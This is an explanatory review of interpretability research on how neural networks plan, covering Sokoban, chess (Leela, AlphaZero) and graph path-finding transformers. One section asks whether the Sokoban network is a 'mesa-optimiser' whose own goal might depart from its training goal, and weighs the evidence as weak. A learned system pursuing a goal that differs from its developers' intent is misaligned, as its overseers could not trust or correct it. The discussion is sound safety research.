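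The evidence favors channels over probes less clearly than the paper suggests. It reports that edits to box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time (±2.1 points), against 82.5% (±2.5 points) for the box probe, and concludes that probes find a predictive representation instead of a causal one, because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. But the two ranges overlap. The 82.5% is a best-case figure from 2024, and both figures count an edit as successful if any alternative action worked. The gap is much wider for agent movement, at 53.2% against 20.7%. The main advantage of channels is that researchers can look up the weights between them to study how the network builds a plan, as well as where it stores the plan.

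### How the network builds a path

Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of a common recurrent design. It stores a second memory, the cell state, alongside the hidden state, and several gates control what goes in and out. Taufeeque and colleagues simplified this by replacing one part at a time with its average. Averaging out the stored cell state lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and doing the same to the gate that controls forgetting lowered it by 2.7%. Averaging out any other gate or the hidden state left no level solved. For most purposes, a layer's new hidden state is therefore close to

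h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are gates. Each gate depends on a weighted sum of the board and the earlier hidden states. The weights come in small grids called kernels, each of which determines how one channel affects another at the same square and the squares around it. Most information passes from tick to tick through these kernels, and the planning algorithm is visible in them.

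**Starting segments.** One set of kernels responds to the picture of the board. In a "box right" channel, these kernels activate a few squares to the right of each box, where a push to the right would move it, and a few squares to the left of each target, which a box moving right would cross to reach the target.

**Extension.** Other kernels lengthen these segments by one square per update. For "box right", a forward kernel copies activity one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Paths grow from the boxes and from the targets until they meet. Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue ahead. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so they are part of a transition model, although nobody trained the network to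 predict anything about the board.

Walls, targets and boxes add negative values to the path channels at the relevant squares. These values cancel activity that would otherwise extend a path past its target or into a wall.

**Pruning.** The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps. On a 20 × 20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It later turned right and hit a wall. The negative value then spread back until the other branch at the fork could grow, and this branch joined the path coming from the box.

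The researchers confirmed the mechanism by forcing the values near that wall to be positive. The network then planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the test at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, including choosing between paths.

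**Selection.** When several directions compete at the same square, their short-term channels inhibit one another until the strongest suppresses the rest, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all. Long-term channels do not take part, so plans for later moves can survive a conflict over the next few.

The agent-movement channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand to push it, and add a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board. The final layers turn this move into an action.

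### Two equally good paths

Taufeeque and colleagues show the mechanisms working together on a level where a box can reach its target in two equally good ways, down and then right or right and then down. At the second tick of the first step, the beginnings of both paths are visible because the board kernels have marked squares around the box and the target. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" have similar values. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the segments and the turning kernels extend them around the corners. Four ticks after the paths first appear, "down" has won the competition at the box's square, so the planned path goes down first.

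A simplified calculation shows how such a small difference can decide the matter. Let d and r be the values of "down" and "right" at the box's square. Suppose that at each tick, each channel reinforces itself with weight a and inhibits the other with weight b:

d′ = a·d − b·r

r′ = a·r − b·d

Subtracting and adding these two lines gives

d′ − r′ = (a + b)(d − r)

d′ + r′ = (a − b)(d + r)

With a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, each tick multiplies the difference between the channels by 1.8 and their sum by 0.6. If d starts at 0.55 and r at 0.50, they are 0.36 and 0.27 after one tick, 0.27 and 0.11 after two, and 0.26 and −0.03 after three. "Right" is then below zero, which eliminates the path that begins with it. The real network has more inputs and passes these sums through its gates, but it works on the same principle.

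If the two values were exactly equal, this rule would never separate them. But the network's weights make "down" reinforce itself more strongly than "right" does, which breaks the tie. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, neither path suppressed the other and both stayed active.

An attribution score for the first move would not show that the network had also planned a second path, or why it did not take that path.

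### Larger boards and other networks

If this account is correct, researchers should be able to use it to repair some of the network's failures. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its final layers accept no other size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe for the next action, so that the recurrent part could run on boards of any size. It then solved some levels three to four times larger in area than those in training, but it failed on simple zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, however much extra computation it was given.

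The cause is visible in the path channels, where activity on a 40 × 40 level faded after 10 to 15 squares because training had made the kernels only as strong as small boards require. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this explanation by multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, after which the network solved the 40 × 40 level and zigzags of up to 25 × 25. The main text of their paper gives the factor for the large level as 1.4, but according to its detailed account, at 1.4 the plan became stuck in a loop and other activity turned chaotic. On still larger levels, the activity fades again even with stronger kernels.

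The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically, based on how well each channel predicted future movements. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels were imperfect, matching the manual labels for box and agent channels on the original network with an F1 score of 73.7%. The original network's winner-takes-all weights took shape within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

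All five networks have the same design, with a board-shaped memory that favours plans laid out square by square. The 2024 study also examined a network without recurrence. A probe could read long-term plans from that network too, with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the network computed a new plan from scratch at every move instead of improving one over time. It is unknown whether it uses similar kernels.

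Parts of the original network also remain unexplained. The 21 unlabelled channels have no clear meaning. The agent sometimes alternates between boxes to save steps, and the account does not explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Does the network pursue a goal of its own?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The concept matters for AI safety because such a system's goal might differ from the one its developers trained it for. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. As evidence, they cite its planning process and the values in its path channels, which they compare to an internal estimate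 of how good each move is. Positive values spread from the targets and negative ones from obstacles, and the network chooses the move with the highest value.

They also argue that these values differ from the training reward, which penalises every step, whereas the path channels do not encode a path's length. To show this, they wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour the path that connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter path, because it needs fewer updates to complete.

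Alternatively, the network may apply heuristics over many steps: continue straight, turn when blocked, retreat from walls and keep the strongest path. The 2024 paper favored this explanation, concluding with low confidence that the network does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. It had found no representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time that a level required did not closely track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

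The later work overturns part of that conclusion because it found coexisting, competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them. However, a path's strength reflects whether it has hit an obstacle and how easily it extends, and there is no evidence that the network estimates how good the whole board would be once the path is complete. This could matter when constraints interact. The 2024 paper describes a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Comparing the final outcomes of complete plans should prevent this mistake.

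The network therefore has a plan representation, much of a transition model, a selection rule and a crude evaluation, which is enough to call what it does planning, though the rules it uses can also fairly be called heuristics. The evidence for this learned planner is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that the network has a goal of its own, which it would need to be a mesa-optimiser. The targets enter the plan through fixed weights that respond to the picture of the board, and no experiment has identified a goal that researchers could change while leaving the planning intact. Researchers have demonstrated the preference that departs from the training reward only with paths they had written into the network's memory.

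### AI agents repeat the study

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of this kind of analysis AI agents can do without human help. They gave six agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents worked together in a system called Station, where they chose their own research directions, ran experiments and read one another's papers. They had no internet access and did not receive the paper by Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung had divided that paper's results into 11 findings.

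Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. It recovered 99.1% of the findings on probing, 63.9% of those on how plans form, and 60.5% of those on interventions. The agents failed to discover that the network plans from both ends. Two other automated research systems had at least as much time for experiments but recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable probing targets early on. Station's recovery fell to 57.9% without two mechanisms that encourage agents to persist with a line of research. The drop was especially large for interventions, which build on earlier probing results.

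An AI model did the scoring, but it agreed with one of the original paper's authors on 64 of 66 judgements. A more serious concern is that the agents' underlying models may have been trained on the paper, which came out in April 2025, before some of the models' cutoff dates. Du and Chung reply that the other systems recovered little and that a finding counted only if the agents' own experiments supported it. Chung also co-wrote the original paper.

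The agents were less successful at proposing ideas that went beyond the paper's findings. One of the original authors rated 24 of these proposals and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, mainly because they dwelt on minor details. The task covered only the probes and edits of Bush and colleagues, and did not ask the agents for an account of the weights like the one Taufeeque and colleagues produced.

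## A chess network that looks several moves ahead

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations. The network's policy output guides which moves the search explores, and its value output predicts the result from each position the search reaches. The engine plays the move the search visited most often. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, researchers switch off the search. The network still plays far better than most amateurs when it chooses each move in a single pass.

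The version researchers have studied is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads move information between squares. It scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Unlike the Sokoban network, it has no memory for improving a plan from one step to the next, so any look-ahead has to happen within the 15 layers.

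During training, the network's policy learned to reproduce how often a search, guided by an earlier network, had visited each move. Looking ahead can improve its performance on this task, but so can memorising which kinds of move usually get the most visits.

### Selecting the puzzles

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) wanted positions that simple patterns would not be enough to solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a record of the best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third.

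They filtered the puzzles using a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was largely forced. This left 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved, that were hard for the weak network, and that had a definite third move to look for.

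In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only response is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Giving away the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Activation patching can test this because the network has activations for every square, including empty ones like h4. SARFA works by removing pieces one at a time, so it can't be used on h4.

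### Patching the square of a future move

Patching requires a second, "corrupted" position to copy activations from, and the result depends heavily on the choice of that position. If the two positions differ in many ways, activations differ all over the network, and inserting almost any of them will disrupt the output. If the corrupted position has an extra pawn that attacks g6, the knight move is obviously bad, and recognizing this requires no look-ahead. The change should ruin the first move only because of what happens later.

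Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate positions for a typical puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also dropped candidates that made the position much better for the player, since a different move might then be best just because it captures a queen. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's output least.

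In the example puzzle, the change is on h6. This square is on the file that the rook attacks from h4, so changing it can prevent the checkmate without affecting the knight's move to g6. In the early layers, patching h6 has the strongest effect, because the two positions differ only there. In the middle layers, the strongest effect is at h4, and in the late layers it is at g6, one of the two squares that determine the knight move's score.

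The same pattern holds across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. That largest effect averaged 0.55.

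### Heads that connect present and future moves

When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example).

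Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so this is strong evidence that the connection matters in those puzzles. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, which suggests that the network has other ways to use information about the third move.

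Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 22 heads, out of the network's 360, whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In the example puzzle, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, where the rook starts. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect. These heads contain part of a transition model, since they encode where a piece could go from a given square.

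Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that copies the way an attention head compares two squares. It estimates the probability that the third move lands on square y, given the first move's landing square t₁:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) ∝ exp[(U h_y) · (V h_t₁)]

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the activations at the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices. On puzzles held out from training, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe alone can't account for the 92%. That figure applies only to these puzzles, which Leela solves and where the replies are forced. In positions with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move to predict.

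### Longer lines

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. When the two squares differed, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the special weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the other weights.

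Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by where pieces land. Each new landing square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on the first square and the rook on the second. For the fifth move, the results depended on the last three landing squares:

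| What happens on moves 3, 4 and 5 | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures on that square | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the third move. For the seventh move, the first two kinds of sequence have about the same effect, and all effects are small. A probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better on this network than on a random one, so looking seven moves ahead, to the player's fourth turn, seems to be near the network's limit.

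The heads are also specialised. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, is more important in five-move puzzles without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, patching any single head has little effect.

The evidence is incomplete for the opponent's moves, which are the second and fourth in the sequence. Probes can read these moves from the activations, but patching their squares shows no significant direct effect when those squares differ from the player's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

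### Two lines at once

A network could look ahead along one line without comparing it with any other. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and predicted with confidence how both lines would continue. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the relevant squares to be different, which left 609 puzzles.

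Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that the network represents both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The output probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If two moves have equal scores and no other move matters, lowering one score by 1 raises the other move's probability from 50% to 73%, even if nothing inside the network connects the two lines. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers found the weights through which competing paths suppress each other.

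L12H12 also seems to treat the lines separately. When both lines had the right pattern of landing squares, it carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's attention and other layers with sparse approximations to trace its computation. They found "parallel reasoning" that fits the design of the policy output, which scores each move based on the squares it starts from and lands on. A search would drop a poor line and spend more computation on a better one, but scoring moves in parallel does not require the network to do this.

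### Search or learned tactical patterns?

The experiments show that information at the landing square of a future move affects the network's choice of current move. This is look-ahead, but it does not establish that the network searches. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, and they do not claim that it searches.

The main rival explanation is that the network has learned tactical patterns that span several moves. It might have a detector for positions where a knight can be sacrificed on g6, a pawn has to capture it and a rook can then reach h4. The detector would need information from h4, so patching that square would disrupt it. An attention head would have to carry this information to g6, and a probe could learn to read the connection. Such detectors would explain all the main results without the network playing through the moves internally.

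This explanation fits the dependence on particular kinds of capture and checkmate. It also fits the results of *Chessformer* (2026), which trained a sparse model on the activations of another chess network, Maia-3. Many of the sparse model's features corresponded to tactical patterns such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, and were most active on the squares involved.

But L12H12 responds to the same relation between squares whether it occurs on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which a separate detector for every combination would not explain. The effect of the piece-movement heads also suggests that the network combines general knowledge of how pieces move with the specific position. The best-supported account is therefore that the network has reusable tactical steps it can chain over a few moves. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated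 pattern matching, and proposes testing networks on slightly modified rules, where memorised patterns should help less.

### Solutions that the network overrides

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, an intermediate layer gave the solution but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

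An intermediate layer might get such a puzzle right by luck. The early layers tend to favour captures, for example, and 77.9% of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing all the others. In 63.4% of cases, the solution was still the preferred move after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, replaced it.

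The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. But when the researchers gave the network the positions after both moves, its value output rated the one after the correct move higher 97.0% of the time. On these puzzles, the search used in training devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training objective did not explain the errors either.

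Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they found the direction in the activations that makes the network favour reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the next-to-last layer the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed.

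The intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive play might help. The steering result supports the safety explanation but does not identify the mechanism, which Sandmann and colleagues also leave open. Their results do show that to predict a network's move, researchers need to know both how it looks ahead and how it weighs the result against other preferences.

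*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a network with fixed parameters and an adjustable skill level relies on deeper layers at higher settings. The network could use the additional steps of computation to look further ahead or to recognise more complex patterns.

### Concepts from good and poor lines

The experiments on Leela start from a known solution and look for its moves inside the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead uses search to find concepts that nobody had named in advance. It studies AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose training method Leela follows. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of moves and many inferior ones, and the researchers looked for a direction in the network's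 activations that separates the preferred line from the rest.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a poor line. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. In this basic form, v = 0 meets every condition, so a useful solution also needs a positive margin between the two sides. Suppose the margin is 1 and each position has only two activations. If the preferred line gives (3, 5) and then (2, 4), while the poor line gives (1, 5) and then (1, 4), the solution is v = (1, 0). The second activation gets no weight because it is the same in both lines.

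Schut and colleagues added poor lines that branch off at later moves, which narrows the set of possible vectors. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The activations come from positions that the search has already reached, so a concept vector distinguishes good continuations from poor ones. Such a vector is closer to an evaluation than to a representation of a plan, and it does not show that the network encodes the whole line when it processes the starting position.

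The researchers then filtered the concepts in two ways. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They chose a version that rarely picked the same moves as the final version in those positions. To pass, a concept had to improve the earlier version's performance on new examples, compared with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only concepts whose vectors could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

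Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for it, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
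| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters three moves later in AlphaZero's line, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

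Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had few participants. The grandmasters might also have improved because the first puzzles prompted them to look for unusual moves, regardless of the concept being taught. The experiment with student networks included a comparison that could reveal such a general effect, but the grandmaster study had no group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions.

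## Transformers that find paths through trees, graphs and block puzzles

In a path-finding task, a network must get from a start node to a goal node in a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way only. Correct algorithms for this task are simple and well known, so researchers can work out what each layer should contain if a network uses one of them, and then check. They have no such exact comparison for Leela, because nobody knows a short algorithm that picks the best move in chess. Researchers can also generate as many new graphs as they like and control how many steps ahead the answer lies. However, following one edge does not change which other edges are open, so path-finding tests how far ahead a network can look but not how it handles interacting constraints.

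### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal, which is one of the leaves, and the root. The network then writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. By the paper's formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many for the network to have memorised.

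The network works backward from the goal to the root, a method known as backward chaining. Each step up the tree has only one edge to follow, whereas a node may have two branches leading down.

For example, suppose the root is 7, the goal is 8, and the edges are 7→2, 7→5, 2→9, 2→4, 5→1, 5→3, 3→8 and 3→6. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the activations at the "8" of 3→8 encode both nodes. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network predicts the next node. Each later layer extends a chain backward, starting from the goal. Its attention head attends to the edge that ends at the top of the chain and adds that edge's start. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads "deduction heads".

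| Layer | What the head finds | Chain at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 8 |
| 2 | 3→8 | 3, 8 |
| 3 | 5→3 | 5, 3, 8 |
| 4 | 7→5 | 7, 5, 3, 8 |

The chain has reached the current node, 7, so the next step is 5. Because the first layer only prepares the information, a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, so this network can climb at most five.

Probes support the account of the first layer. At the position of an edge's end, they could read the whole edge with an F1 score of 1.00 after that layer, compared with 0.11 before it. To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching that swaps a component's output only between inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the same content. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 should write the same thing for any two trees that have the same node two edges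 above the goal, however much the trees differ elsewhere. The score is

recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where each L is a prediction error: after the swap, for uniform guessing, and for the intact network. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. Ordinary patching would have shown that the heads matter, whereas this test also checks what they encode.

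### Paths longer than the network is deep

Many paths in these trees are longer than five edges. Suppose the path runs eight edges, from A to I. After layer 4, the chain at the final position contains only F, G, H and I. In the same layers, the network has also been climbing from other nodes, at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. If one of these "register tokens" holds C, D, E and F, and another holds A, B and C, the last two layers can attach both pieces to the main chain.

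This works only if the partial chains overlap. The registers come before the goal in the prompt, and information in this transformer flows only forward, so the chains' starting points cannot depend on the goal. A probe recovered the chains from the registers with an F1 score of 92.8%. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the registers' activations with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

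The network also has a fallback for long paths. Its last two layers raise the scores of nodes directly below the current one, unless those nodes are the tips of branches. This is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away. When the scrubbing test included this rule, the explanation recovered most of the network's performance at all path lengths. The detailed analysis covers only one network and prompts that list the edges from the tips up to the root.

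The chain is a plan representation, and the edge lookups act as a transition model. The network doesn't have to compare routes, because a tree has only one route from the goal to the root. The depth limit applies only to what the network computes before writing a node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can solve such tree problems if it writes out the intermediate steps.

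### Merging paths in graphs

In a general graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so the path back from the goal can branch too. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next node on a path through a directed graph without loops. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a network must search from the start to find the goal.

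Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Simple random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly at a lookahead of five. A six-layer network trained on an even mix of lookaheads was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Another network, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but no higher.

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the successful networks use "path merging", which does at every node what the tree network did at only a few registers. The activations for each node encode the set of nodes reachable from it. If node 1's set contains 3, and node 3's set contains 5, one attention step can add 5 to node 1's set. Each merge can double the number of steps a set covers, so successive layers can cover 1, 2, 4 and then 8 steps, whereas a deduction head adds one edge per layer. The method also works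 in reverse, using the set of nodes that can reach each node.

To check this, they reconstructed the computation for individual inputs:

1. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, and then to a large value, and marked it as important if the score of the network's answer dropped.
2. They worked back through the earlier layers, marking weights that affected the answer or the weights already marked.
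3. They replaced node labels and removed position information in the prompt to find out which parts of it each marked weight depended on.
4. Starting from the first layer, they kept the operations whose inputs they could trace to earlier ones, and linked these into a graph of the computation.

An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path through to the output. This held for almost all of 2,000 inputs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. The test discards any operation that does not fit the hypothesis, so it can show that merging takes place but cannot rule out other methods, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. Many merges also joined smaller sets than they could have, which helps explain why the network trained up to 12 steps failed beyond 14.

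### What transformers can represent and what they learn

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that reach can grow exponentially with depth. They studied transformers that write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends, then backs up and tries another. Two layers are enough for the search itself. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can also look ahead

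1 + 2^(k−3)

steps before choosing a branch, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger did not reliably reduce the training they needed. Letting them write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

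Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from carefully chosen examples and apply it to new graphs. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the training than from the architecture. The shape of the graph matters too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes of a grid are connected but generalised poorly on sets of separate chains.

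### A shortcut in place of a plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks even easier. In a "path-star" graph, several paths of equal length lead from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. If the paths are 4→9→2→6 and 4→7→1→8, and the goal is 8, the network should write 4, 7, 1, 8.

Language models normally train by predicting each token from the correct text before it. When the network predicts 1, its input already includes the 7, and only one edge leaves 7. It can therefore learn to follow that edge without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to people's reactions.

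The cheat fails only for the first node after the start, where the network has to choose between 7 and 9. Once the network predicts the other nodes by following edges, only this choice can still teach it to plan. To choose correctly, it has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and a partly correct method scores no better than a guess. If each of four steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 possible combinations, and only the right one would improve the score.

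On new graphs of the same shape as those in training, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, so the networks were choosing a path at random. This happened with transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, a different architecture. Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When the researchers forced a random first node, the networks in most cases followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time, wherever the goal was.
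- Networks that trained on writing the path backward, from goal to start, learned the task.
- Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, which makes the cheat impossible, led to success on some of the easier graphs.

Every step such a network writes follows a real edge, so its output looks like a planned route. A researcher who studied only the later steps would find a mechanism for following edges and could easily mistake it for part of a planner.

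### Replications and revisions of the path-star result

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same failure on path-star graphs of several sizes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also reproduced it in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, where accuracy stayed at 50% on graphs with two paths. When they trained networks to predict the next two tokens instead of one, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples, even though the networks still wrote one token at a time.

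Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes: start, middle and goal. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start. In the solution, the first layer attends one position back and copies the goal. The second layer finds the goal in the edge list and returns the node before it, which is one step of backward chaining. Under two-token training, the goal is itself one of the answers to predict, which directly trains the first layer to attend one position back. Under next-token training, the first layer's training signal comes only through the second layer, which is still untrained, and they proved that this initially moves the first layer's attention away from the goal.

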